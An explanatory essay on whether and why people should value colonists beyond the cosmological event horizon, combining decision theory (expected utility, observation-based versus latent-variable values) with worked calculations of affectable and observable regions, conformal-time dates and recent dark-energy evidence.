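# Valuing people and places beyond the cosmological event horizon

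## The colony that can never report back

The expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the acceleration lasts, every observer has a cosmological event horizon, a boundary beyond which no signal from events happening now can ever reach that observer. Most of the galaxies we can see through telescopes already lie beyond our horizon, and people could one day send ships to places from which no message can return. Whether we have reason to care about people living there, and what that care could be based on if we can never hear from them, are questions for ethics and decision theory (the study of rational choice) as much as for cosmology.

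In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines a ship that leaves at nearly the speed of light for a faraway supercluster, a very large grouping of galaxies. By the time its passengers have arrived and set up a colony, the expansion of the universe has accelerated too much for them ever to send a message back. Yudkowsky asks whether founding the colony is worth the effort on purely altruistic grounds, for the sake of the people who will live there and be happy. Altruism has to be the whole justification, because the people who pay for the ship get no trade, scientific results or news from the colony.

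Most of the essay is about a single photon, sent into the void between superclusters, which eventually gets so far away that it can no longer affect anyone here. Yudkowsky asks whether we should think it still exists. Being wrong about the photon harms nobody, so he added the ship as an afterthought to show why a person might need an answer. He returned to the ship four years later in *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012) to argue against verificationism, the view that a sentence has meaning only if its truth would make some difference to what we experience. The claim that the ship still exists beyond the horizon makes no such difference, but it bears on what planners should do, because they would not bother to send a ship they thought would stop existing on the way.

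### Why acceleration cuts off contact

The physicist Wolfgang Rindler coined the term "event horizon" in *Visual Horizons in World Models* (1956), where he defined a horizon as a frontier between observable and unobservable things. Expansion alone does not produce an event horizon. Suppose an ant walks one centimetre a minute along a rubber rope that starts out a metre long. If the rope gains a metre every minute, the ant covers a hundredth of it in the first minute, a two-hundredth in the second and a three-hundredth in the third. These fractions shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so the ant eventually reaches the end, though the walk is extremely long. If the rope instead doubles in length every minute, the fractions are a hundredth, a two-hundredth, a four-hundredth and so on. They never add up to more than a fiftieth of the rope, so the ant can never reach anything beyond that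 first fiftieth, even though it keeps walking.

Light crossing an expanding universe is in the ant's position. Ćirković (2002), in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, imagines cosmologists who initially think their universe contains only ordinary matter. Such a universe expands ever more slowly and has no event horizon. The cosmologists then discover a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space that drives exponential expansion and so creates an event horizon.

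The location of the event horizon depends on how much of the expanding distance a signal can cover in all the time that remains. Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, points out that we can see galaxies that are receding faster than light. The expansion at first carries their light away from us, but the light later starts to get closer. *Accelerating Universe and Event Horizon* explains the loss of contact roughly by saying that the relative speed of two distant objects eventually reaches that of light. Such objects do lose contact if the acceleration never ends, but their relative speed is a poor guide to where the horizon lies.

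The colony loses the ability to send messages home before it loses the ability to receive them. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) considers explorers travelling at the speed of light toward the farthest places that anything leaving now could reach. Once they pass the halfway mark, neither they nor any signal they send can ever get home, though messages from home can still reach them for some time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay put this in terms of relativity, saying that the colony lies in the future light cone of your present self (the set of events that a signal sent from here and now could reach), but no future version of you lies in the colony's. A colony closer to home might escape this, and one within our own small group of galaxies certainly would, because gravity holds the group together against the expansion of the universe.

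The location of an event horizon depends on the observer. *Effect of cosmic backreaction on the future evolution of an accelerating universe* (2012) stresses that an observer in our group of galaxies and one in some very distant region have different event horizons. A colony that is out of contact is therefore always out of contact with somebody in particular. The colonists are at the centre of their own horizon, and their neighbours may know how they are getting on.

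### Agents, models and utility

Some terms from decision theory help us say precisely what it would mean to value the colony. An agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it expects them to bring about. Here it is the person or government that decides on the launch. The agent's observations are the data it receives, such as the sight of the shipyard, the glow of the engines, and radio reports that grow fainter and then stop. Its world-model is its account of what exists and how things change, which it uses to predict further observations and to compare actions.

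Most of what a world-model contains is inferred. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020), an essay on what human values are about, gives the example of trees and rocks, which we infer from the light that reaches our eyes. Latent variables are quantities that an agent infers, or that its model implies, without observing them directly. In the founders' model, these include whether the ship survives the crossing, how many people are alive in the colony a thousand years after landing, and whether those people are happy. Before the launch, such variables differ only in degree from the position of an atom in a nearby tree, which the founders do not observe either. Once the ship has gone far enough, the difference becomes one of kind, because no instrument at home could ever collect data on them.

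A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. It can cover outcomes the agent has never thought of. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) allows for this by defining the value of an outcome to a person as how the person would judge it on encountering it. For the colony, that judgment has to be hypothetical, because physics prevents anyone who stays at home from encountering it. Wentworth adds that an agent never needs to work out its total utility, only how the total changes with the things its actions influence, so a founder can care about each colonist without picturing any of them.

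Since the founders do not know how things will turn out, they have to weigh each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *w*, P(*w* | *a*) is the probability of *w* if the agent does *a*, and U(*w*) is its utility. The agent picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose that building the ship reduces utility by 10 units and a flourishing colony adds 100. The colony has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, and if it fails, it fails too late for any sign of the failure to reach home. Launching then gives a 30 percent chance of 90 and a 70 percent chance of −10, for an expected utility of 20. Staying put gives 0, so the founders should launch. The calculation needs only the probabilities they hold on launch day, so they can make it even though they will never learn whether the colony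 succeeded.

### Three questions about the colonists

Someone might hesitate over the launch for three different reasons. They might be unsure whether the colonists will exist at all once nobody at home can detect them. They might wonder whether, and how much, the colonists' lives matter to people who will never have any dealings with them. Or they might have a question about the founders' own reasoning, namely what the colonists' value attaches to in an agent's model of the world.

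Yudkowsky's wording does not separate the first two. He asks the reader either to judge the colony worth the effort or to think that the ship vanishes before it arrives. That leaves out someone who is quite sure the colonists will exist but does not care about them. The 2012 version has the same gap. It establishes that nobody would pay for a ship they expected to vanish, so the colonists' existence is necessary for the launch to be worthwhile, but it leaves open whether their existence is enough.

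Yudkowsky holds that the tested laws of physics imply that the ship continues to exist, so believing in it takes no extra assumption. One commenter objected that existence is a relation between things, not a property that each thing has by itself, so the photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky once it can no longer affect him. Another asked whether the passengers should worry that Earth will vanish behind them. This is a fair test of the relational view, which has to treat the ship and Earth alike.

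Whether the colonists matter is a separate issue, which one commenter addressed with a harsher case. Someone locks a person in a black box that tortures its occupant for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence. The commenter considered the suffering plainly bad even though nobody outside will ever observe it. The commenter also noted that you cannot interact with your future self and can only bring that self about, much as the founders bring about the colonists. The box differs from the colony because a passer-by could in principle break it open during the torture, while nobody at home can observe the colony. But the example still shows that someone can care about an outcome without expecting to see it.

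Someone who has decided that the colonists exist and that their lives count can still be puzzled about what the value attaches to. There are two candidate answers.

The value might attach to observations that the agent's model predicts. An observation-based utility function takes as its only input the sequence of observations that some agent receives. If that agent is one of the founders, the function has to give a thriving colony and a wrecked ship the same score, because the two look the same from home. In the numbers above, that leaves the 10 units of cost, set against whatever the founders get from watching the launch and following the ship until it fades. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a similar argument about belief. A person who thinks the universe stops at the edge of what could ever affect them expects the same experiences as everyone else, so this reader could not see the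 point of arguing about it. The choice of whose observations to use makes a large difference, because the colonists will observe a great deal about their own lives.

The alternative is that the value attaches to latent variables, here the part of the model that represents the colonists and how they live. A utility based on latent variables can score the thriving colony and the wreck very differently, even though nobody at home could tell them apart. Wentworth thinks human values are like this. For example, he may want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living a happy life, even if he never finds out. He also sees a problem, which is that latent variables belong to a model, and a model can contain things that don't exist in the world. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that value.

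### Colonists and strangers

The founders bring the colonists into being and then lose them. Most people beyond the horizon, if there are any, did not come from such a colony. Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for the region that a light signal leaving here now could eventually reach. Whatever lies outside it is beyond our influence forever. We may still see the galaxies out there. As Davis explains, their old light keeps arriving, though we will never see them as they are today. Anyone living in such a galaxy now is a stranger, and nothing we do from now on can help or harm them.

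Both groups are out of contact, but we are causally connected to them in different ways. In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky suggests that we can talk meaningfully about things we can locate by tracing causes and effects in either direction. Someone who saw the shipyard can trace the chain forward to the ship and over the horizon. For strangers in a galaxy whose early light has reached us, we can trace that light back to the young galaxy and then reason forward to whoever might live there now, but nothing we did is part of that chain.

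The difference affects decisions. Suppose the founders' utility is a sum, with one term for the colonists and another for the strangers. Launching changes the colonists' term. The strangers' term is the same whether or not the ship leaves, so it drops out of the comparison, however large it is. As Wentworth observes, we therefore cannot infer from a person's choices how much they value people whom those choices never affect. Paying for the ship is some evidence that a founder cares about the colonists, but a founder who cares deeply about the strangers will act exactly like one who cares nothing for them.

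Some utility functions are not sums of separate terms, though. Someone who wants the average life in the universe to go as well as possible has to compare the colonists' prospects with the lives of everyone else, including strangers too far away to influence. If the strangers are mostly happier than the colonists would be, adding the colony lowers the average. For that person, whether the ship should leave could depend on how happy the strangers are.

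## Which events can be affected, seen, both or neither

We can affect a distant place only if light leaving here now can eventually reach it, and we can learn about that place only if light from there can reach us. We can answer both questions exactly within the standard model of cosmology, using a measure of distance that does not change as the universe expands.

### Distance in an expanding universe

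Cosmologists track the expansion with the scale factor, written *a*(*t*). It is the distance between two widely separated galaxies at time *t*, divided by the distance between them today. It was close to 0 just after the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and is 1 now. In the standard model, a cosmological constant makes the expansion accelerate, and the scale factor grows without limit. Ord notes that this growth will approach an exponential, with distances doubling every 12 billion years.

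Comoving distance is ordinary distance divided by the scale factor. A galaxy 10 billion light years away today has a comoving distance of 10 billion light years, and that stays the same even when expansion has carried the galaxy to an ordinary distance of 20 billion light years. From here on, distances are comoving unless marked as ordinary, so they are the distances we would measure today.

Light always moves at speed *c* through the space around it. In a short time d*t* it covers an ordinary distance of *c* d*t*, which amounts to a comoving distance of *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*). Adding up these steps from the Big Bang onward gives the comoving distance that light has had time to cover by time *t*:

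*d*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *c* / *a*(*t*′) d*t*′.

Light crossing an expanding universe is like an ant walking along a stretching rubber rope. Each step has the same length but covers a smaller fraction of the rope. An event horizon exists when light's future steps, adjusted for the stretching, add up to a finite distance. *Cosmic event horizons and the light-speed limit for relative radial motion* (2019) sets out this test. If the scale factor grows as *t* to the power *q*, where *t* is time, the sum is finite only when *q* is greater than 1. In a universe of matter alone, *q* is two thirds, so light eventually gets everywhere. Growth as the square of time would produce a horizon, so Davis's requirement that expansion become at least exponential is stricter than necessary.

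In the standard model the sum is finite. Light that set out at the Big Bang and travelled forever would cover 62.9 billion light years. Call this total *D*. Now consider a ray of light that left somewhere at the Big Bang and is passing Earth today. It has already covered *d*(now), which is 46.4 billion light years, so we can observe places out to that distance. It has *D* − *d*(now) still to go, or 16.5 billion light years, and a signal that we send alongside it will get just as far. This gives Ord's central relation, which holds at every time:

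observable radius + affectable radius = *D*.

As the universe ages, the observable radius grows and the affectable radius shrinks by the same amount, currently about one light year per year. The two were equal when the universe was 4.1 billion years old. Before that, there were galaxies our region could have reached but could not yet see.

### Ord's boundaries

The affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of the number in the observable universe. Each year about three galaxies leave the affectable universe, while primordial gas that will later form about 25 galaxies enters the observable universe. The yearly loss is only about one part in five billion of the affectable volume. Ord calculates that waiting a million years would put roughly 0.02 percent of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about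 20 percent.

An observer who stays on Earth and waits forever will eventually receive light from places up to 62.9 billion light years away. Ord calls this region the eventually observable universe. For most of these places, only the early part of their history will ever be visible. Someone who went to the edge of the affectable universe, 16.5 billion light years away, could see 62.9 billion light years from there, so our descendants could between them see places up to 79.4 billion light years from Earth. Ord calls this larger region the ultimately observable universe, though no single observer could see all of it.

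For people who want news from a colony, the limit is much closer. The outward trip and the returning signal must together fit within the 16.5 billion light years that light can still cover. A ship can therefore go at most half that distance, about 8.2 billion light years, and still report back. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so only an eighth of the affectable galaxies, around two billion, lie within this limit. Settlers can reach the other seven eighths but will never be able to tell home that they arrived, which matters a great deal to a planner who values only what home will observe.

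All these figures assume that dark energy, whatever is driving the acceleration, stays constant. They also depend on measurements of the expansion rate and the amount of matter. *Evolution of the Cosmological Horizons in a Concordance Universe* (Margalef-Bentabol, Margalef-Bentabol and Cepa, 2013) derives an exact formula for the distance to the event horizon. With the slightly older measurements used in the paper, the formula gives about 15.7 billion light years, compared with Ord's 16.5 billion.

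### Why the Hubble volume is not the limit

A signal sent now can reach some galaxies beyond the Hubble volume, the sphere within which galaxies recede from us more slowly than light. Its radius is currently 14.4 billion light years. Many people, including some physicists, have mistakenly treated it as the limit of our reach, because it seems that a signal could never catch up with something moving away faster than light.

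*Expanding Confusion*, by Davis and Lineweaver, collects examples of this and related mistakes from textbooks, popular books and research papers. One is from *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, where Krauss and Starkman located a horizon by setting the recession speed equal to the speed of light. That works in a universe with a cosmological constant and no matter, where the expansion is exactly exponential, but our universe still contains a lot of matter.

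Light that we send out can eventually catch a galaxy that recedes from us faster than light, because the light's speed relative to us is not fixed. The light moves at *c* relative to the galaxies it is passing, and those galaxies are also receding from us. Its ordinary distance from us therefore grows by more than a light year per year, and this rate increases as it gets farther away.

Light from such a galaxy can move away from us at first and later start approaching because the Hubble volume is growing. Once the edge of that volume has moved out past the light, the light is in a region that recedes more slowly than *c*. Davis and Lineweaver calculate that all the light we now receive from the universe's first five billion years or so initially moved away from us. They also calculate that every galaxy with a redshift above 1.46 is receding faster than light today. (Redshift measures how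 much the expansion has stretched light waves on their way here. At a redshift of 1.46, the waves arrive 2.46 times as long as when they left.) Astronomers had already observed hundreds of such galaxies when the paper came out.

The affectable universe extends about two billion light years beyond the Hubble volume. This shell is relatively thin, but because it is outermost, it contains about a third of the galaxies we can affect. A planner who treated the Hubble volume as the limit of our influence would wrongly exclude them. In the very distant future, when matter has thinned out and expansion is almost exactly exponential, the two boundaries will converge at a proper distance of 17.3 billion light years.

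### Four classes of events

The boundaries so far sort places, but contact depends on when something happens as well as where. A galaxy 10 billion light years away is inside the affectable universe, but nothing we do today can affect what happens there tomorrow. We therefore need to sort events, each of which happens at a particular place and time. Margalef-Bentabol and colleagues define the event horizon as a surface in space and time that separates the events an observer will be able to see from those the observer never will.

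Events are easier to sort using conformal time, which advances by one unit whenever light covers another billion light years of comoving distance. As the universe expands, each unit takes longer in ordinary years. The Big Bang is at 0 and today is at 46.4. The infinite future fits into the remaining 16.5 units, because light leaving today will never cover more than 16.5 billion light years of comoving distance. To check whether light from one event can reach a later one, we can subtract their conformal times and see whether the result is at least the comoving distance between them in billions of light years.

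Something that leaves home now can affect an event at a distance of *x* billion light years and at conformal time *τ* if *τ* − 46.4 is at least *x*. Light from the event will eventually reach home if 62.9 − *τ* is greater than *x*. An event can meet both conditions, only one, or neither.

If an event meets both conditions, we can affect it and someone at home can later see the result. Adding the two conditions shows that this is possible only when *x* is less than the return limit, which is half of 16.5. The first harvest in a colony 5 billion light years away is one example.

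We can observe many events that we cannot affect. These include everything we have ever seen through a telescope and many things happening now. If a star explodes today in a galaxy 10 billion light years away, its light will reach us in about 16 billion years, but nothing we do could prevent the explosion.

There are also events we can neither affect nor observe. Suppose strangers live in a galaxy 20 billion light years away. We can see that galaxy's history only up to about 3.1 billion years ago, however long we wait. Nothing that leaves here now will ever arrive there, so we can neither see nor affect what the strangers are doing today.

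The remaining events are those we can affect but never observe. They matter most to the question of what concern for the colonists can rest on. They include everything that happens in a colony founded beyond the return limit, and the later history of every colony outside our own small group of galaxies, even one that reports home for billions of years. An action can greatly change such events without changing anything people at home will ever observe, so maximizing a utility function based on those people's observations can require the opposite action from maximizing one based on the colonists' lives.

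If people last long enough, most of what we can affect falls into this class. Ord expects stars to keep forming for between 1 and 100 trillion years, but after about 150 billion years, groups of galaxies not bound to each other by gravity will no longer be able to affect one another. Ord calls the time after that the era of isolation and thinks the most lives could be lived then.

This sorting assumes an observer who stays at home, and other observers would sort some events differently. Light that leaves the strangers' galaxy today, 20 billion light years away, needs 10 units of conformal time to reach a point halfway between them and us. A ship that leaves home today at close to the speed of light arrives there at the same moment. The settlers on board could therefore see what the strangers are doing today, although nobody at home ever will.

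### Two launches

Suppose two ships leave today at effectively the speed of light, one for a galaxy 5 billion light years away and the other for a galaxy 10 billion light years away.

The nearer ship lands at conformal time 46.4 + 5 = 51.4. Light from the landing takes another 5 units to reach home, at 56.4. Light from the colony has to leave before 62.9 − 5 = 57.9 to reach home at all. People at home can therefore see whatever happens in the colony between 51.4 and 57.9.

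The farther ship lands at 46.4 + 10 = 56.4. Light from that galaxy must leave before 62.9 − 10 = 52.9 to reach home. The colony starts 3.5 units too late for anyone at home to see it begin.

To turn these readings into dates we need the scale factor. Loeb (2002), in *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy*, gives a formula for a universe of matter and a cosmological constant:

*a*(*t*) = (Ω_M / Ω_Λ)^(1/3) × [sinh(1.5 × √Ω_Λ × *H*₀ × *t*)]^(2/3).

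Here Ω_M and Ω_Λ are the shares of today's energy density that come from matter and from the cosmological constant, *H*₀ is the present rate of expansion, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially once its argument is large. Ord uses 0.308 for Ω_M, 0.692 for Ω_Λ and 14.4 billion years for 1/*H*₀. With *t* in billions of years, the formula becomes

*a*(*t*) = 0.7635 × [sinh(0.08665 × *t*)]^(2/3).

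It equals 1 at *t* = 13.8, as it should. The other ingredient is the distance that light can still cover once the scale factor has reached some value *a*. In billions of light years, this is

*r*(*a*) = 14.4 × ∫ d*u* / √(0.692 + 0.308*u*³),

where *u* stands for one divided by the scale factor and the integral runs from 0, the infinite future, up to 1/*a*. Setting *a* to 1 gives 16.5, which is today's affectable radius.

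When the nearer ship lands, 11.5 of the 16.5 units are left. The integral equals 11.5 when the scale factor *a* is 1.48, which happens when *t* is 19.9 billion years. The universe is now 13.8 billion years old, so the ship lands 6.1 billion years from now. The same steps give the other dates.

| Conformal time | Units left | Scale factor | Billions of years from now | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
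| 46.4 | 16.5 | 1.00 | 0 | Both ships leave |
| 51.4 | 11.5 | 1.48 | 6.1 | The nearer ship lands |
| 52.9 | 10.0 | 1.71 | 8.4 | The farther galaxy's last visible moment |
| 56.4 | 6.5 | 2.66 | 15.9 | The farther ship lands, and home sees the nearer landing |
| 57.9 | 5.0 | 3.46 | 20.4 | The nearer colony's last visible moment |

Observers at home can see the nearer colony's first 14.3 billion years, between 6.1 and 20.4 billion years from now. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years. If the colony lasted a trillion years, observers at home would see less than 1.5 percent of its history.

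Events in the farther galaxy during the next 8.4 billion years can be seen from home but not affected. For more than seven billion years after that, events there can be neither seen nor affected from home. Once the ship lands, what happens there can be affected from home but will never be seen from it.

Observers at home also never see the farther ship disappear. The ship passes the return limit about 11.8 billion years after launch, and light it gives off beyond that point never reaches home. Telescopes at home would show the ship approaching the limit more and more slowly without ever reaching it. Any message sent from home to the farther colony in the next 8.4 billion years will still arrive, even though no reply can return.

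When ships are slower, people at home can see a larger share of the galaxies they reach being settled. Ord points out that a ship which keeps up a constant fraction *f* of the speed of light can reach *f* times as far as light can. The outward trip to a galaxy at distance *x* takes *x*/*f* units of conformal time and the returning light takes *x*, so people at home can see the landing only if *x* is less than 16.5 × *f* / (1 + *f*). At a tenth of the speed of light, the ship can reach places up to 1.65 billion light years away, and people at home can see landings up to 1.5 billion light years away. About three quarters of the galaxies within reach are then close enough for a landing to be seen from home, compared with an eighth for ships at nearly the speed of light. But the slow ships can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies.

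Holding a constant speed also takes fuel or stops along the way, because anything that coasts through expanding space gradually slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) calculates this effect for stars flung out by pairs of giant black holes at about a tenth of the speed of light. Even with unlimited time, such a star travels only about 850 million light years, roughly half as far as a ship that maintains the same initial speed.

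### What home sees, and what the colonists notice

Contact with the nearer colony tapers off gradually. Suppose the colonists send home a greeting every year, starting on the day they land. Each greeting has farther to travel than the one before, so they arrive more than a year apart. The one-year gap grows by the same factor as the wavelength of the light, which is the scale factor when the greeting arrives divided by the scale factor when it left.

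| Colony's age when the greeting leaves | Arrives at home, in billions of years from now | Gap between greetings at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | 1.8 years |
| 5 billion years | 26 | 2.4 years |
| 10 billion years | 42 | 4.5 years |
| 14 billion years | 89 | 54 years |
| More than 14.3 billion years | Never | None |

Everything else in the colony appears to slow down by the same factors. Someone at home watching the colony in its 14-billionth year would need 54 years to see one year of its life. Since the colonists send only one greeting a year, one greeting will be the last to reach home. It arrives more than 400 billion years from now, when the gap between greetings has grown to over ten billion years. Nobody at home could tell it was the last, because another might still be on its way.

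The light also reddens. Light from a green lamp lit on landing day is infrared when it reaches home, because its waves have stretched to 1.8 times their original length. Light sent 14 billion years into the colony's history arrives with waves 54 times their original length.

Seen from home, the colony fades faster than it appears to slow down. Davis explains that, besides the usual spreading of light with distance, two effects make a source look fainter, each by the same factor as the redshift. Each photon arrives with less energy, and fewer photons arrive each second. Ord's paper counts this factor only once. If the colony gives off a constant amount of light, it looks about four million times fainter when observers at home see it at an age of 14 billion years than it did on landing day.

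Loeb shows that the apparent width of a distant source eventually stops changing, even as its light keeps fading. For the colony's galaxy, the final width is a little under half of what it was when people at home saw the landing. Loeb compares this to watching something fall into a black hole, where the image freezes at one moment and fades away. The same thing is already happening to galaxies we can see now. We will never see a galaxy with a redshift of 5 as it was more than about 6.4 billion years after the Big Bang.

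In principle, some light from before the cutoff is always still on its way, but it eventually becomes impossible to detect. Krauss and Starkman estimate that the wavelength of light from distant objects grows by a factor of about 5,000 every 150 billion years. After a little more than two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays would arrive with wavelengths longer than the width of the horizon, so no instrument could register them.

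The colonists notice nothing when they pass out of contact, because the horizon they cross is centred on home and nothing in the space around them marks it. Davis and Lineweaver make the underlying point that galaxies receding from us faster than light are at rest in their own surroundings, where the ordinary laws of relativity describe how things move.

The colonists can't tell when the cutoff comes by looking toward home, either. When the last light that can reach home leaves the nearer colony, the colonists there see home as it was about 12 billion years earlier, and it appears to be running at half speed. Messages from home will keep arriving, more and more slowly, for as long as the colony lasts, but no reply the colonists send after the cutoff will reach home.

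## Whether the loss of contact is permanent

The dates calculated for the two ships hold only if dark energy keeps its present density forever. If that density falls, a message from the farther colony may still reach home.

As before, there is an event horizon only if the integral for the comoving distance that light can still cover,

∫ *c* / *a*(*t*) d*t*, taken from now to the end of time,

is finite. Its value depends on how the scale factor *a* will grow. In the long run that depends mostly on dark energy's equation of state, *w*, which is its pressure divided by its energy density.

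### What each value of *w* implies

If *w* is constant, the density of dark energy changes in proportion to *a*^(−3(1 + *w*)). Ordinary matter has a *w* of 0 and thins out as volume grows. A cosmological constant has a *w* of −1 and does not thin out at all. In a flat universe the expansion rate is proportional to the square root of the total density. Once dark energy with a *w* above −1 outweighs everything else, the scale factor therefore grows as *t* to the power *q*, with

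*q* = 2 / (3(1 + *w*)).

We saw that the integral is finite only if *q* is greater than 1, which requires *w* to be below −1/3. Turyshev (2026) notes in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* that the expansion accelerates under the same condition. At exactly −1/3, the scale factor grows at a constant rate, like the rope that gains a metre every minute, and light eventually reaches everywhere.

If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, dark energy thins out slowly but still drives acceleration forever, so there is a horizon, though it lies farther away than in the standard model. If *w* is below −1, dark energy is called "phantom", and its density rises as space expands. The scale factor then becomes infinite at a finite date, the Big Rip, and the integral ends there. With a *w* of −1.1, that happens about 114 billion years from now. Shortly before then, the horizon closes in so far that even the galaxies in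 our own small group can no longer exchange signals.

The table assumes the same expansion rate and share of matter as Ord does, and the row for −1 gives his distances. Distances are in billions of light years.

| Constant *w* | Light can still cover | Farthest colony that can report home |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 14.3 | 7.2 |
| −1 | 16.5 | 8.2 |
| −0.8 | 23.7 | 11.8 |
| −1/3 or higher | No limit | No limit |

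At −0.8, the colony 10 billion light years away could report its landing and some of its early history, but contact would still end permanently.

### If dark energy fades, or the universe collapses

Dark energy might also change its behaviour later. If it stayed constant until the farther ship lands, 15.9 billion years from now, and then suddenly began to thin out as matter does, the expansion would slow from then on and the integral would grow without limit. The colonists' message about the landing would reach home 53 billion years after they sent it, with its waves stretched to about 3.2 times their original length. A real change would be more gradual, but assuming a sudden one keeps the arithmetic easy.

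In this future, everything that happens in the colony eventually becomes visible from home, so the colonists never lost contact. Anyone who had given them up as lost was relying on a model that predicted the future incorrectly. Given enough time, we could also reach the strangers 20 billion light years away.

But if dark energy only fades to a lower density and stays there, the acceleration resumes once matter has thinned out. The event horizon is then more distant, but colonies beyond the new return limit can still never report home.

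If dark energy's density becomes negative, the expansion can stop and reverse, and the universe ends at a finite date. Light then has only a finite time to travel. Distances shrink toward zero at the end, which helps light reach more distant galaxies, but in the usual models the total comoving distance it can cover is still finite. A collapsing universe in these models therefore has event horizons even though its expansion no longer accelerates.

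Whether a colony can signal home depends on when the collapse comes. If dark energy turned negative when the farther ship landed, and the universe then lasted another 53 billion years, the message about the landing would certainly get home. It would arrive sooner than in a universe whose expansion only slowed. If the collapse ended too early, the message would not arrive in time. Signals that arrive late in the contraction can be bluer than when they left, because their wavelengths shrink as the universe contracts. In the last moments, each place loses contact with all the others.

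### The evidence in late 2026

To find out whether *w* changes, cosmologists compare the distances of faraway objects with their redshifts. Type Ia supernovae, a kind of exploding star, serve as lamps of known brightness. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, and that distance serves as a ruler. The cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see, adds information about the early universe. Most teams then fit the formula

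*w*(*a*) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*),

in which *w*₀ is the value today and a negative *w*ₐ means that *w* has been rising. A cosmological constant has a *w*₀ of −1 and a *w*ₐ of 0.

The current debate draws heavily on data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. In *DESI DR2 Results II*, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) applied the ruler to more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with measurements of the microwave background, these data favoured changing dark energy over a cosmological constant at 3.1σ. If dark energy were constant, a mismatch of at least 3σ would occur by chance about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want 5σ before claiming a discovery.

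Adding supernovae gave results from 2.8σ to 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue. Recalibrating the catalogue behind the 4.2σ figure has since lowered that result to about 3.2σ, according to *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026). New estimates of the masses of the supernovae's home galaxies moved the results from the other two catalogues to 3.2σ and 3.4σ.

The Dark Energy Survey, which used a telescope in Chile, has published an analysis of its full six years of data. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) combined the survey's supernovae and its own measurement of the ruler with the way matter clusters and bends light. The table compares their results with those of two other groups. Camilleri and colleagues merged two catalogues into one of 2,884 supernovae. Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark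 Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, used the bending of light measured by a different camera.

| Data | *w*₀ | *w*ₐ | Distance from a cosmological constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Energy Survey alone | −0.84 | −0.44 | 2.2σ |
| The same with DESI | −0.84 | −0.53 | 2.3σ |
| The same with DESI and the microwave background | −0.82 | −0.63 | 3.0σ |
| 2,884 supernovae with both surveys' rulers and the microwave background | −0.86 | −0.60 | 3.3σ |
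| Hyper Suprime-Cam with DESI and supernovae | −0.83 | −1.23 | 2.4σ |

All five rows show a preference for changing dark energy, but they share much of their data, so they are not separate confirmations. When Abbott and colleagues left supernovae out of the full combination, a 2.6σ preference remained. But Camilleri and colleagues found only a weak preference when they used a Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra adjustable numbers. *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) concludes that the recalibrated supernovae do not strongly exclude a cosmological constant.

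Small errors could also imitate much of the signal. Turyshev calculates that a mismatch of 0.02 magnitudes between nearby and more distant supernovae, about 1 percent in distance, can look like a *w*ₐ of −0.56. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) describes an analysis of DESI's first-year data in which removing 194 nearby supernovae eliminated nearly all the advantage of models with changing dark energy. DESI's later data favour these models even without supernovae, so nearby supernovae can't be the whole explanation.

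A more radical challenge came in 2025, when Young-Wook Lee's group at Yonsei University in Seoul argued that the brightness of a supernova depends on the age of the star that exploded. After correcting for age, the group concluded that the expansion has already stopped accelerating. The following June, Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that astronomers had answered the claim and that the expansion is still accelerating. Shortly before the dispute, Turner (2025) had written in *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* that the evidence for acceleration was "iron-clad", provided that matter is spread nearly evenly on large scales.

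We can't yet tell from this whether there is a horizon. If we extend the fit in the third row of the table into the future, with matter making up 31 percent of today's energy, the acceleration ends about nine billion years from now, dark energy dwindles to almost nothing, and every colony can eventually report home. But the formula is a straight line fitted to the past. Turyshev treats it as a convenient summary of the expansion so far, not as a physical theory, so it is weak evidence about the distant future. A cosmological constant remains a reasonable working assumption, but a planner should no longer treat it as settled. DESI has finished its five-year map, and according to *New 3D map of Universe could solve dark energy mystery*, the analysis could confirm or rule out the hints within a couple of years.

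### How likely is a collapse?

To predict the future we need a physical model of dark energy. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, tried one in which dark energy is the energy of a field that fills space. The field starts near the top of a hill and rolls toward a valley on one side, and its potential energy at each point is

*V*(*φ*) = *V*₀ + ½*m*²*φ*² + ¼*λφ*⁴,

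where *φ* is the value of the field, *m*² is negative and *λ* is positive. The floor of the valley can lie above or below zero. If it lies below, the total energy density eventually falls to zero, and at that moment the expansion stops and contraction begins.

Fitting this model to data from DESI, the microwave background and supernovae gave a 93.8 percent probability that the floor is negative. This total includes an 81.6 percent probability that the potential energy is already negative today and a 12.2 percent probability that it becomes negative later. By contrast, *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) calls a collapse a "remote possibility".

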